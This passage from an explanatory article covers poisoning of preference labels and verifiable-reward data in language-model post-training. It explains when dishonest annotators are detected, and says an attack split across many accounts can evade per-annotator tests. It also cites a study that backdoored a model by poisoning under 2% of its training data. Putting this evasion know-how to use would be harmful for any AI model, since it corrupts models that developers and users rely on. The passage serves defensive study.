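| Correction for random flips | Flips are random and their rate is known | No |
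| Trimming | At most *K* labels are wrong, wherever they are | No |
| Reliability weights | Ordinary DPO still starts in roughly the right direction | No |

Detection depends on the share of one annotator's labels that are bad. Someone who reverses thousands of judgments is easier to catch than someone who reverses five. How well robust training works depends on the share of bad labels in the whole dataset, no matter how many people produced them. It therefore makes sense to remove prolific bad annotators first and leave scattered errors to the training method.

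A narrow attack split across accounts can go unnoticed because each account has too few bad labels for an individual test to detect, and the total is too small to stand out in the whole dataset. If the attackers supply most of the labels on the target topic, robust training may even favour their labels. New labels from trusted people on likely targets are a better protection because they don't depend on the original annotators.

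### Rewards that a program can check

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards needs no preference labels. A program checks the model's answer to a maths problem against a known solution, or runs the model's code against tests, and rewards the model when the result is correct.

In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that this kind of training uses no outside preference labels, so a dishonest annotator has nothing to flip. They assume that one trusted provider runs the training, and note that attacks are possible when untrusted computers generate the responses. The training data is still a weak point. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) implanted a backdoor by poisoning less than 2% of it.

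Guo and colleagues used maths, science and coding tasks whose answers a program could check. Developers still need human judgment to decide whether a birthday message is warm enough, a medical answer too cautious or a description of a politician fair, because no such check can settle these questions. An attacker who wants to slant a model's political answers would target the labels that record those judgments.
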